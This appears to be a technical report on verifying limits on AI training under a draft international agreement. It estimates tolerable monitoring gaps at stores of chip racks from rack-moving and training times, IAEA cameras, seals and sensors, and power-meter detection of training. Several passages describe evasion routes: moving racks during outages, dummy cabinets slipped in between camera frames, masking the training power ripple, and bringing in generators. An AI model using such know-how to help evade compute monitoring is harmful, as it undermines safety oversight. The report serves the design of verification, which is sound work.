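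Inspectors could also look for traces where the job ran. Baker and colleagues list some signs of undeclared computing at a data centre, including declared work that runs more slowly than it should and chips that draw more power than their declared work needs. Both signs could help if the borrowed racks, or their power supply, came from a data centre already under inspection, but not if the job ran in a building the inspectors did not know about.

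### Two standards for the limit

The longest tolerable gap depends on what the inspectors want to be able to promise. If they want to promise that there has been no hidden use, the gap must be shorter than the full round trip. A country that tries to run the job will then still have racks missing when the inspectors return, so if the recount finds every rack present and genuine, nobody can have completed the job.

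Somebody could still use the chips for smaller jobs. The draft requires approval for training above 10^22 FLOP, and in the example a round trip for a job of that size takes 12.5 hours if handling takes an hour per rack, or 4 hours if it takes six minutes. Somebody could also use the chips to run an existing model. Scher and colleagues think it is much harder to verify that existing AI isn't doing dangerous work than to verify that nobody is creating a new AI. A gap limit based on training therefore rules out only secret violations of the training limits.

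The other possible promise is timely warning, meaning that somebody can stop the job before it finishes. This is a tougher standard because a country that doesn't mind getting caught has no reason to bring the racks back, so the return leg doesn't count. If the outward leg takes half the handling time, the shortest time to a finished model is t0 + √(2Ch/p). If each rack also starts work on arrival, this time drops to t0 + √(Ch/p). Excluding t0, that is half the time of the original round trip.

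| Job and handling time per rack | Full round trip | Job finished, all racks start together | Job finished, racks start on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, 1 hour | 5.2 days | 3.7 days | 2.6 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, 6 minutes | 40 hours | 28 hours | 20 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP, 1 hour | 40 hours | 28 hours | 20 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP, 6 minutes | 12.5 hours | 8.8 hours | 6.2 hours |

These figures leave out t0 and assume the store holds enough racks. For example, the fastest job in the top row needs about 125 racks, and the one below it needs about 395.

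The time to a finished job resembles the IAEA's current detection time, which can run from a diversion until the country has weapon material. But a warning is timely only if it leaves enough time to respond. The longest tolerable gap is therefore the time to a finished job minus the time inspectors need to reach the store, confirm that racks are missing and stop the job.

If the job takes 2.6 days, or 62 hours, as in the top row, and inspectors need 12 hours to reach the store, they would have 50 hours left to decide what to do, find the other building and shut it down. If that took two days, they could wait only a couple of hours after the monitoring failed before setting off. In the bottom row, the job could be over before they arrived.

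The draft's dispute procedures are too slow for any of the jobs in the table, which would all finish within the five days that an accused country has to explain itself. Scher and colleagues chose five days as a faster version of the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they say it may need to be shorter still. A challenge inspection is quicker, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before the host must let inspectors in. But the inspectors first have to know which site to challenge, and they can't work out where the racks went from an empty space in a storeroom.

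Timely warning of a 10^24 FLOP job may therefore be impossible unless inspectors live on site, but it may also be unnecessary. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, to leave a margin for better algorithms. Training a single model just above the limit would be a serious violation but probably not a catastrophe.

A much larger job would leave more time to respond. Because of the square root, 100 times as much computation takes ten times as long, provided the store has enough racks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 26 days if each rack takes an hour to handle, or about eight days if each takes six minutes. An inspectorate could apply the two standards to different jobs, promising no hidden use at the legal limits and timely warning of the much larger runs whose consequences would be hardest to cope with. This analysis covers only a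 single gap. Repeated gaps could let a job continue from a saved copy, so they need separate treatment.

### Chips that can run where they stand

All of this assumes that the racks have to move. If they stand in a working data centre with the power switched off, the operator may only need to switch it on again. Handling time is then close to zero, and the formula becomes

T = t0 + C/(pN)

Each extra rack shortens the job, so there is no longer a best number of racks. There is also no return trip, so the job becomes hidden almost as soon as it finishes and the operator turns off the power. The two standards still require different amounts of time for a response, but they start from the same figure.

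| Racks on site | Running in place, 10^24 FLOP | Running in place, 10^23 FLOP | Moving at 1 hour per rack, 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 hours | 3.9 hours | 5.2 days |
| 500 | 7.8 hours | 47 minutes | 5.2 days |
| 1,000 | 3.9 hours | 23 minutes | 5.2 days |

This is awkward for the draft agreement. Under its plan for bringing chips under monitoring, data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are if their owners add enough security, while clusters below 1,000 have to move to other facilities. If the technical body then orders everyone to switch off, the largest clusters will be in buildings with all the power, cooling and networking they need, so those sites would have the shortest tolerable gaps.

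Moving the racks to a bare warehouse helps a lot, but perhaps not enough. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification and enforcement should aim to make violations far harder, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. For 500 racks, the move lengthens the shortest job from 7.8 hours to 5.2 days, a factor of about 16. At six minutes of handling per rack, the factor is only five. Scher and Thiergart add, however, that weaker measures can still be useful in combination.

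The protection comes mainly from the lack of a power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. By that ratio, 500 racks would need about 90 megawatts, although newer chips need less power for the same computation. Few warehouses have nearly that much power, or enough cooling. A building that receives borrowed racks needs power and cooling too. A 62-rack job would need about 11 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts. Detection may not help if the building is an ordinary data centre with a legitimate reason to be there.

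A country could also bring power to the racks, using generators or a new cable. That would replace the handling time with a longer t0. If it took three days to connect 500 racks in the warehouse, the whole job would take about 80 hours, compared with 125 hours for moving 62 of them elsewhere. Inspectors must therefore estimate both times and use the shorter one. They should also check for new cables and cooling pipes on ordinary visits, because a country could install these before the gap began.

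A check at the gate would help with both routes. The draft's commentary cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving certain missile plants. Similar checks on vehicles entering and leaving a chip store could reveal generators coming in and racks going out, even while the indoor cameras were down.

If the cables and switches between the racks are removed, each rack has to train alone. The example rack would then need 163 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 16 days to reach 10^23, no matter how many other racks were stored with it. Scher and Thiergart propose something similar for working data centres, where a group of, say, 128 chips would keep its fast internal links but have an outside connection too slow for training. Cables are easy to put back, however, so the switches should go to another site. Better methods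 for training over slow connections would also weaken this protection.

For racks that still have a power supply, the best safeguard is probably a power meter that the operator does not control. In a building where every chip should be off, inspectors would only have to look for power use beyond lighting and ventilation. Many sites will be harder to judge because some chips will be off while others serve the public. Kimpson and colleagues developed a way to recognise training in such a site's power use. About once a second, training alternates between heavy computation and a lighter phase in which chips exchange results, which produces a regular ripple in the power reading. Their method tracks the ripple even as its frequency drifts.

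On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, when the operator did not try to hide them. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. Eight ways of hiding the ripple were tested, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. The strongest variation hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs. In small-scale training, an operator disguising the work needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same quality of model.

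The results have not yet been tested against measurements from a real data centre, and other loads with a similar rhythm can trigger the alarm. The one-day figure is also less reassuring for a site that could finish its job in eight hours. Even so, a meter changes which limit applies when the cameras fail. If it keeps recording on every power line into the building, and nobody has brought in generators, inspectors can largely rule out use in place and apply the longer limit for moving racks. If the same power cut stops both the cameras and the meter, inspectors have to apply the shorter limit from the moment power could have returned.

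## Measured times for moving racks and training models

Nobody appears to have published a timed round trip for AI racks, probably because a company has little reason to move a working cluster to another site, train one model and move it back. But manufacturers publish what their racks weigh and how to disconnect parts of them, and a few operators have said how quickly they filled a data hall. We can use these figures to replace the formula's assumed handling times with rough estimates. There is better evidence for training times because companies compete to publish short ones.

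### What a rack weighs and needs

The GB200 NVL72, the example rack in the formula, weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kW, according to TechRadar. Many data centres can supply only about half that to a rack. Each of the machine's 18 compute trays has four ports for the network that joins racks into a cluster, according to Nvidia's guide *Hardware*. That makes 72 network connections per rack, in addition to the power cables and coolant hoses.

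Its successor, the GB300 NVL72, needs slightly more power and cooling. Lenovo lists a power draw of 135 kW for its version, with peaks of 155 kW. Liquid carries away about 90 percent of the heat. Each rack needs 59 litres of coolant a minute if the coolant arrives at 25°C, and 177 litres if it arrives at 45°C.

Nvidia says the NVL72 rack of its 2026 generation, Vera Rubin, weighs roughly 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes). The roughly 5,000 copper cables connecting its chips sit in four ready-made cartridges, so a team moving the whole rack could leave them in place. Gigabyte's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists four 110 kW power shelves (440 kW in total), while the GB200 rack has eight 33 kW shelves (264 kW). Both totals include spare capacity, but a hall wired for the older racks might not be able to run the new ones at full power. By July 2026 Nvidia had Vera Rubin racks running at several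 cloud companies, so a store set up under a future agreement would probably contain them.

Transport is the easy part. By weight alone, a lorry that carries 20 tonnes could take 14 GB200 racks or 11 Vera Rubin racks. The 62 racks in the earlier one-hour example would fit in five loads.

Cooling is harder to improvise. With coolant at 35°C, 62 GB300 racks would need about 5,500 litres a minute, and the pumps, pipes and heat exchangers have to be in place at the receiving building before the first rack arrives.

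The power ratings also lower the earlier estimate of 11 megawatts for a 62-rack job. At 120 kilowatts each, the racks draw 7.4 megawatts. Cooling adds to that, but the total could still be below the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably detect, so inspectors shouldn't count on satellites to find the building.

### Building a hall and filling one

Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024, is the best-known example of a fast build. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, the company turned a dormant industrial building into a working AI data centre in about 122 days, then doubled it to around 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, reports a more relevant figure of 19 days between the first rack rolling onto the floor and the start of training.

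A country could have built the hall years before the cameras failed, perhaps as an ordinary data centre. In the cautious case it did, so inspectors cannot count on the 122 days of construction time. That leaves the 19 days, which covered far more racks than a cheater would take.

Colossus started with about 100,000 chips, at 64 to a rack, or nearly 1,600 racks. If all of them were in place by the nineteenth day, the builders installed and connected one every 18 minutes, day and night. If training began on half of them, the builders completed one every 35 minutes. Nvidia does not say which estimate is more accurate. In either case, the builders were working with new racks and a new network, and they had not rehearsed the work, as people planning a violation could.

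Installation is also getting faster. Microsoft tracks "dock-to-live" time, which runs from the delivery of new chips until they are in service. In the spring of 2026 it said it had cut this time by nearly 20 percent in its biggest regions since the start of the year. By July it was reporting a cut of nearly 50 percent over its full financial year. Microsoft gave no figure in days, so these percentages can't be used in the formula, but they suggest that a handling time measured in 2024 is already too long.

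### Seven hundred racks in three days

The fastest documented removal is probably the one Elon Musk ordered in December 2022 to empty Twitter's data centre in Sacramento. His team hired trucks and moving vans and took out more than 700 racks in three days, according to Business Insider's report on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. That averages about one rack every six minutes around the clock, and the rate during working hours was higher if the crews stopped to sleep.

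Asia Business Daily's *Moving?* adds that the workers came from a removal firm that was available immediately and charged a tenth of an earlier quote. Removing the racks from the building evidently did not require specialist labour.

The servers were unstable for two months afterwards, and Musk later called the shutdown a mistake. Fortune (2023) reports his explanation that many of Twitter's functions were hard-coded to that one site and broke when it closed. A training job isn't tied to a building in this way, so the instability is weak evidence that rough handling would damage the equipment enough to stop a cheater.

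The six minutes cover only the removal of ordinary web servers from Sacramento. The crews had no deadline for connecting the racks at the other end and did not have to bring them back. AI racks also have coolant hoses and tolerate bad connections less well. The earlier assumption of six minutes per rack for the whole round trip is therefore aggressive, though a country with more crews and loading doors than Musk had might manage it.

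### Draining, recabling and fault-finding

Service manuals give times for some of the smaller steps. In Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, a technician blows compressed air through a GB300 tray for about five minutes to drain it, then fills it with nitrogen. With a single compressor, draining 18 trays would take about an hour and a half. Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack* allows about ten minutes of compressed air for a manifold, the upright pipe that distributes coolant to the trays.

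These instructions are for replacing a part, and a cheater moving whole racks could probably skip most of the draining. Lenovo ships complete racks filled with pressurised nitrogen, and a rack in long storage would presumably be kept that way, so it would need coolant on arrival but no draining before departure. The cheater could leave the coolant in for the return journey, because Lenovo permits a switched-off rack to sit with its usual coolant inside at 10 to 70°C.

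Inspectors could add a cheap check by recording the nitrogen pressure in every stored rack and sealing the coolant connectors. A team that used the racks would then have to drain the coolant, refill the racks with nitrogen and restore the seals before the inspectors came back.

There is no published time for disconnecting the power and hoses of a whole rack. Lenovo notes that unplugging a power cable may take two people because the plugs are so tight. The hoses should be quicker, because Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* describes coolant connectors on individual servers that a technician can work with one hand.

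The only figure for recabling comes from a weak source, the blog of the installation company Introl. Its post *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters* puts the fibre work at 2.8 hours per rack for two people. If that is right, 20 pairs of technicians working in parallel would finish a rack about every eight minutes. The pace depends on how many technicians the country can send, and a country willing to break a treaty can presumably find 40. It could also lay and label the fibres in advance, so that the technicians would only have to plug them in.

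Another Introl post, *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, gives 12 to 16 hours for flushing a coolant loop. It gives inconsistent weights for the rack, so its other numbers may also be unreliable. In any case, a country could flush the loop in a prepared hall long before the gap began.

Nvidia says the Vera Rubin design cut the assembly of a compute tray from nearly two hours to five minutes, and the figure in a later announcement is one minute. Tom's Hardware saw a demonstration in which a tray slid together in minutes. These are times for building a tray from its parts, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to connect a rack to a building. Faster assembly would, however, help a cheater repair a broken tray.

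The time needed to find faults is the largest unknown. Imbue, an AI company that set up its own H100 cluster, warns that a single unreliable link among more than 12,000 could slow an entire training run. Meta (2024) sees network-cable failures most often early in a server's life. A moved rack may be similarly prone to these failures, since workers have just unplugged and reconnected every external cable. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* also call for the latest firmware on a new installation, and some clusters need coordinated updates.

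None of these companies says how long it takes to find the faults after a move. A cheater could shorten the search by bringing a few spare racks and leaving out any that malfunctioned. The racks may also have worked together before they went into storage, in which case their firmware should already match.

| Step | Published time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing racks | About 6 minutes per rack | Ordinary web servers, one way |
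| Draining coolant | 5 minutes per tray, 10 per manifold | Replacing a part |
| Recabling | 2.8 hours for two people | Fibre for one rack |
| Flushing a coolant loop | 12–16 hours | Work a country can do in advance |
| First rack to first training | 19 days | A cluster of about 100,000 chips |
| Unplugging power and hoses | None known | Requires an estimate |
| Loading software and firmware | None known | Requires an estimate |
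| Fault-finding after a move | None known | Requires an estimate |

### Three estimates of the round trip

Combining the Twitter and Colossus figures gives a middle estimate of roughly half an hour of handling per rack. On the way out, one team can load racks while another installs them, so the slower team determines the time, which is 18 minutes per rack at the Colossus rate. On the way back, the racks only need to go into their old places, with no cables to connect or test, so unloading and loading might add 6 to 12 minutes at the Twitter rate.

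The fixed time covers driving, getting into the store, loading the software and finding faults. Six hours seems about the minimum for a well-rehearsed team, and a full day is more plausible. Three days would allow for a network problem that is hard to fix. These figures are judgements, and a trial with real racks could easily change them.

| Estimate | Handling per rack | Fixed time | Round trip for 10^24 FLOP | Round trip for 10^23 FLOP |
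|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 minutes | 6 hours | 34 hours | 15 hours |
| Middle | 30 minutes | 1 day | 4.7 days | 2.2 days |
| Slow | 1 hour | 3 days | 8.2 days | 4.6 days |

Each row assumes GB200 racks at 40 percent utilisation and a store large enough for the cheater to take the best number of racks. In the middle estimate, the larger job needs 88 racks and the smaller one needs 28. In the fast estimate, each rack starts work as soon as it arrives, and the larger job needs about 280 racks.

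A badly prepared country could take longer than the slow row shows, perhaps weeks, as xAI did with a much larger cluster. But a limit on monitoring gaps has to hold against a competent cheater, so the fast and middle rows matter more.

Newer racks would shorten these times. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin has up to four times the training performance of the previous generation. If a rack were four times as fast, the middle estimate for 10^24 FLOP would fall from 4.7 days to 2.8, with only 44 racks. Few jobs are likely to reach the advertised maximum.

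A hurried installation might also run below 40 percent utilisation. Halving the utilisation would lengthen the middle estimate for 10^24 FLOP only to 6.2 days, because the cheater would respond by taking more racks.

### What the training benchmarks measure

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how quickly companies can train a given model to a set quality. Nvidia published these results for its chips in the June 2026 round. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the training time.

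| Model | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 4.46 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 512 | 7.43 | 63 |
| Llama 2 70B, light fine-tuning | 512 | 0.4 | 3 |

The two minutes in the top row is the time a very large model took to reach the benchmark's quality target, which, as Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* explains, is far short of a finished model. The row therefore doesn't show that every gap limit is hopeless, as it would if full training took two minutes. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, some 10,000 times as many as the benchmark run used, though the benchmark chips were faster.

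The benchmark is still useful evidence about scale, because 8,192 chips at 72 to a rack fill 114 racks, a little more than the 88 in the middle estimate. Companies can evidently make that many racks work together on one job and get useful results within minutes. The clusters were already running properly, however, so the measured times don't include getting them to that state.

The last row of the table covers a different kind of job, light fine-tuning, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, here with a method called LoRA. It took 24 seconds on 512 chips. No practical limit on monitoring gaps could rule out a job that short. The draft agreement is not meant to prevent such jobs, since its limit on post-training is far higher.

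### Durations of real training runs

The companies with the strongest models rarely disclose how long training took or how much computation it used, so the best figures come from models that anyone can download. DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market that does arithmetic just as fast but has slower links between chips. The main training stage took just under two months. Based on the model's size and the amount of training text, training used a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or three times the draft's limit on new training.

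OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. At 40 percent utilisation, that would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of this size would take less than nine days on 10,000 H100s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used much more compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and was trained on up to 16,384 H100s.

These runs also let us check the assumed 40 percent utilisation. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's figures work out to about 35 percent of the chips' half-precision peak, even though it did much of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format. The assumption is therefore realistic for an experienced team on a stable cluster, but may be too high for racks delivered the day before.

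Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which a model produces many answers to each problem and the developer adjusts it towards the answers that score well. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. The company disclosed in 2025 that training an experimental version took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and that training the released version took about 80 hours on the same number of chips. The two runs used about 142,000 chip-hours in total, roughly a twentieth of what V3 had needed.

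At 40 percent utilisation, those chip-hours would amount to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the draft's limit on post-training. The true figure is probably lower, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, and chips usually do that at well below their peak speed. A developer could therefore make a large improvement to an existing model without clearly exceeding the limit. The lower speed also makes FLOP a poor guide to how long such a job takes, and inspectors would do better to count chip-hours. If the work divided perfectly, 10,000 chips could repeat both R1 runs in 14 hours.

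### Run times at 40 percent utilisation

The table below gives the running time alone, for H100-equivalents at half precision. The second column shows how many GB200 racks would supply each amount of computing capacity.

| H100-equivalents | GB200 racks | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 10,000 | 56 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
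| 100,000 | 556 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

These times are two and a half times as long as those in the draft agreement, and they seem closer to current practice, judging by DeepSeek's V3 run. Under the table's assumptions, V3 would have taken 47 days to train on 2,048 chips, and its main stage took about 54. A cautious inspectorate might still prefer the draft's faster 8-bit settings.

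At half an hour per rack, moving six racks takes three hours, which adds little to a 29-day run. Moving 556 racks takes more than 11 days, far longer than the seven-hour job they would run, so the bottom row is realistic only if the chips can run without being moved.

### How fast the requirement falls

According to the draft agreement, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. This is close to an estimate published in 2024 by the research group Epoch AI, which studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

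The estimate covers the main stage of training, so it excludes improvements from post-training methods such as the one behind R1. Storage alone would not stop the trend, because researchers can look for better methods without the stored chips. An agreement that also restricted AI research might slow it.

If the parties kept the 10^24 FLOP limit, the shortest round trip with a given set of racks would stay the same, but the resulting model would get better over time. After two years of threefold annual improvement in training efficiency, 10^24 FLOP would train a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, nearly three times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

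If they lowered the limit to keep pace, the tolerable gap would have to shrink. The next table uses the middle estimate for moved racks and 10,000 H100-equivalents that can run in place.

| Years after the start | Limit on new training | Round trip with moved racks | Running in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 4.7 days | 2.9 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.1 days | 23 hours |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 days | 8 hours |
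| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.7 days | 2.6 hours |

Having to move the racks gives some protection against this trend. As the job shrinks, the cheater can save time by taking fewer racks, but still needs a day for driving and fault-finding. Chips running in place don't have this fixed delay, so their tolerable gap falls by the full factor of three each year. A time limit written into a treaty would soon be too long for them, so the treaty would need to set a schedule for shortening the limit or give a body the power to shorten it.

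The forecast is uncertain enough that the schedule should be open to revision. After two years, the round trip with moved racks would take about 73 hours at the slow end of Epoch AI's range and 41 hours at the fast end. For chips running in place, the corresponding figures are 21 hours and 2.5 hours.

New hardware adds to the problem only if it enters the store. A rack that went into storage in 2026 will be no faster in 2029, but the methods for using it will have improved. An inspectorate could therefore calculate each store's limit from the racks it holds, then shorten that limit as the methods improve.

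### Beside the IAEA's goals

Estimates for the round trip range from 15 hours to 8.2 days, all well under the IAEA's shortest timeliness goal of one month. For a 10^24 FLOP job, the fast estimate is about a day and a half, and the middle estimate is less than a sixth of the one-month goal. The slow estimate happens to fall within the 7 to 10 days that the IAEA allows for turning plutonium metal into weapon parts.

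The table below applies the three IAEA goals to chips. The second column gives the number of consecutive 10^24 FLOP round trips that would fit into each period at the middle estimate. The third gives the largest single job that a store of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete in that period, including the time to move its racks out and back. The last gives the number of H100-equivalents that would take the whole period to reach 10^24 FLOP, ignoring handling time.

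| IAEA goal | 10^24 FLOP round trips that fit | Largest job from 10,000 H100-equivalents | Stock that needs the whole period for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 6 | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP | About 1,000 |
| Three months | 19 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | About 320 |
| One year | 78 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | About 80 |

In a month without monitoring, 10,000 stored H100-equivalents could train a model with nearly three times the training computation of DeepSeek-V3. Three months could allow close to the training computation of Llama 3.1 405B, and a year would allow more than three times that of Llama.

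The IAEA's one-month goal would be short enough for a store of about 1,000 H100-equivalents, or six GB200 racks, if the only concern were training a new model. For post-training at the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP, it would be short enough for only about 100 H100-equivalents, which is less than one rack.

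## Blind intervals and failures in cameras, seals and sensors

A large chip store would need monitoring equipment whose gaps last hours rather than weeks, since the fastest estimate above for removing racks, training a model on them and returning them is 15 hours. The IAEA's cameras and seals are the obvious ones to borrow, but the agency chose them for nuclear material, which takes longer to misuse and is often much harder to move. Some of their gaps are deliberate, because a surveillance camera takes still pictures and records nothing in between. Others come from flat batteries, broken parts and lost power.

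| Device | What it records | What its failure leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance camera | Still pictures at set intervals | Whether anything moved after the last good picture |
| Metal seal | Whether someone opened it, but not when | Whether anyone entered since the last visit |
| Electronic seal | The time and length of each opening | Whether anyone entered after the log stopped |
| Power or coolant sensor | Electricity used or heat given off | Whether the chips ran where they stand |
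| Motion sensor on a rack | Movement of that rack | Whether the rack left its place |

### Ten minutes between pictures

The IAEA's surveillance cameras take pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, according to its article *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*. Still pictures use less battery power than film and are easier to analyse. The intervals are longer in storage facilities than in enrichment plants. Gabor Hadfi, the head of the surveillance team, explained that if moving the material requires a crane, even infrequent pictures will reveal suspicious activity.

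The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) gives a general rule for the blind interval between pictures. The interval should be much shorter than the least time needed to remove an item, and the camera should catch a moving item in at least two pictures so that inspectors can tell which way it went.

A ten-minute interval fails this test for server racks, most of which have wheels. A stored rack may have no cables or hoses to disconnect. If two people push it at half a metre per second across 20 metres of the camera's view, it is visible for 40 seconds. To guarantee two pictures, the camera would have to take one at least every 20 seconds.

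| Image interval | Pictures of one rack crossing the view | Pictures in 90 days | Time to fill a 150,000-picture card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 40 | 7.8 million | 1.7 days |
| 10 seconds | 4 | 778,000 | 17 days |
| 1 minute | 0 or 1 | 130,000 | 104 days |
| 5 minutes | 0 or 1 | 26,000 | 1.4 years |
| 10 minutes | 0 or 1 | 13,000 | 2.9 years |

The last column assumes a 2-gigabyte card in the IAEA's 2011 cameras. A 64-gigabyte card would hold 32 times as many pictures of the same quality, or about 18 months' worth at ten-second intervals. Reviewing them all would be a lot of work, but a camera can be set to save only those in which something has changed. Richter, in *Containment and Surveillance*, reports that this can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20.

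Pictures taken every ten minutes are more useful if the camera points at the racks themselves, because a removed rack leaves an empty place in every picture until it returns. To hide the removal, a country would have to take the rack out and bring it back between two pictures. But ten minutes might be enough to wheel a dummy cabinet into the empty place. If the country later swapped the real rack back in between two pictures, a recount would find nothing wrong.

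A store could therefore take pictures about every ten seconds at the doors and over the racks. Opening a door could also trigger a faster series, since the IAEA's newer cameras accept signals from seals and other sensors and can take a picture every second, though this would cause some false alarms.

Another option is to make the racks slower to move. The owner could take off the wheels and bolt the racks to the floor, or inspectors could have the doorway blocked with concrete blocks that only heavy machinery can move. Removing the racks would then take longer and involve equipment that is easy to photograph, like the crane in a nuclear store.

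Ordinary cameras also need light. If the lamps go out, a camera may keep running for days and record only darkness, which inspectors would have to count as an observation gap. The IAEA has a battery-powered backup lamp, and its software scans incoming pictures for black ones.

### Seals with and without a clock

A seal lets inspectors tell later whether someone opened a door or lid, but it does not keep anyone out. Inspectors thread a wire or optical fibre through the door or lid and join the ends inside the seal. The IAEA's most common seal is a small metal cap with unique markings on its inner surfaces. Inspectors replace about 16,000 of these a year and take the old ones to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with earlier records.

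That comparison takes time, so inspectors at a chip store might not learn for days or weeks whether a suspected gap had occurred. In 1977 the IAEA described inspectors' inability to recognise a counterfeit metal seal on site as a drawback. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that a new seal that inspectors can check on site is gradually replacing the old type.

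Neither kind of passive seal shows when someone opened it, so a broken one can leave a gap going back to the last visit. An electronic seal sends a pulse of light through its fibre about eight times a second and logs the time, date and duration of every opening. If the log shows one opening of 40 minutes, someone could have removed racks, but could not have taken them elsewhere, trained a model and returned them in that time. If a recount then finds every rack present and genuine, inspectors can rule out such a trip.

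Two 40-minute openings three days apart would be more worrying, because racks could leave during the first and return during the second. Inspectors should measure the possible absence from the first opening to the last. The length of each opening limits how many racks could have gone through. At the pace of the Twitter removal, 40 minutes is enough to move six or seven racks. Seven GB200 racks would need more than three weeks to reach the draft's limit on new training, but only 2.3 days to reach its limit on post-training. A larger crew could move more racks, so inspectors should test the pace at the actual door.

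Seals have weaknesses too. The IAEA has an independent body assess every seal design for vulnerabilities so it can correct them, and it has replaced an early electronic seal with a more secure one. It also often pairs fibre-optic seals with metal ones. An apparently intact seal is strong evidence that nobody entered, but inspectors should not rely on a single design.

### Using a seal to bridge a camera outage

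Suppose the cameras in a warehouse fail for five days, slightly longer than the middle estimate of a round trip for new training. If an electronic seal on the only door worked throughout and logged no opening, no rack can have left through that door. The inspectors can keep relying on their last count, so the camera failure need not cause a custody break. A metal seal could support the same conclusion, but only after headquarters had checked it.

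This works only if the door was the only way out. The IAEA says inspectors must examine the enclosure, the wire or fibre, and the seal itself. For a warehouse, the enclosure includes the walls, roof and floor. The IAEA already uses laser scanners at nuclear plants to confirm, to within millimetres, that nobody has altered a structure since the last scan. Inspectors could scan a chip store the same way after a camera outage.

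Seals on individual racks would add a second layer of protection. The fibre of the IAEA's electronic seal can be more than 1,000 metres long, so one loop could pass through many racks, and up to 32 seals can share a connection. A laser curtain, which detects anyone entering a protected area, is an alternative to sealing each container separately. The IAEA had installed such systems at five nuclear facilities in four countries by the end of 2024.

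A sealed door does not stop chips from running behind it. If the racks still have power and cooling, someone may be able to operate them from outside the room. Inspectors would also need seals on the circuit breakers and coolant valves, or sensors that show whether the racks are running.

### Sensors for heat and movement

The IAEA has a similar problem with research reactors, which could be producing plutonium if they run above their declared power. It measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water and calculates the reactor's power from them. This should also work for liquid-cooled racks. By Lenovo's figures for the GB300, a rack at full power would warm its coolant by roughly 10 to 30°C, depending on the flow. In a store where every chip should be off, even a much smaller rise would be suspicious. An operator could bypass the sensor by connecting other pipes, so inspectors would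 also need power meters.

A sealed, battery-powered motion sensor on each rack could record that the rack had moved even if every camera had failed. The IAEA similarly mounts a neutron detector on containers of spent fuel travelling between sites, to check that nobody alters the contents on the way. The detector's battery lasts up to eight weeks, which is long enough for a journey. In a store that inspectors visited every 90 days, a sensor with the same battery life would leave about five weeks uncovered before each visit.

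### Batteries, memory and the link to headquarters

A power cut becomes an observation gap when the batteries run out, and how long they last varies widely. The three-hour figure below comes from *The modular integrated video system (MIVS)* (Gartner and Dawes, 1990), which describes the video system that replaced the IAEA's film cameras.

| Equipment | Time without outside power |
|---|---|
| Video system, 1990 | At least 3 hours |
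| Server for several cameras, 2011 | About 48 hours |
| Neutron detector for transport | Up to 8 weeks |
| Portable camera, 2011 | Up to 100 days |
| Electronic seal, 2011 | About 2 years |

An 18-hour power cut would leave a 15-hour observation gap with the three-hour battery, which matches the fast estimate for removing the chips, post-training a model and returning them. The power cut would have to last 63 hours to leave the same gap with the 48-hour battery. Portable cameras and electronic seals could keep recording through almost any ordinary power cut. Mains power saves inspectors from changing batteries, but it leaves the equipment dependent on the operator's supply, as the IAEA noted in 1977.

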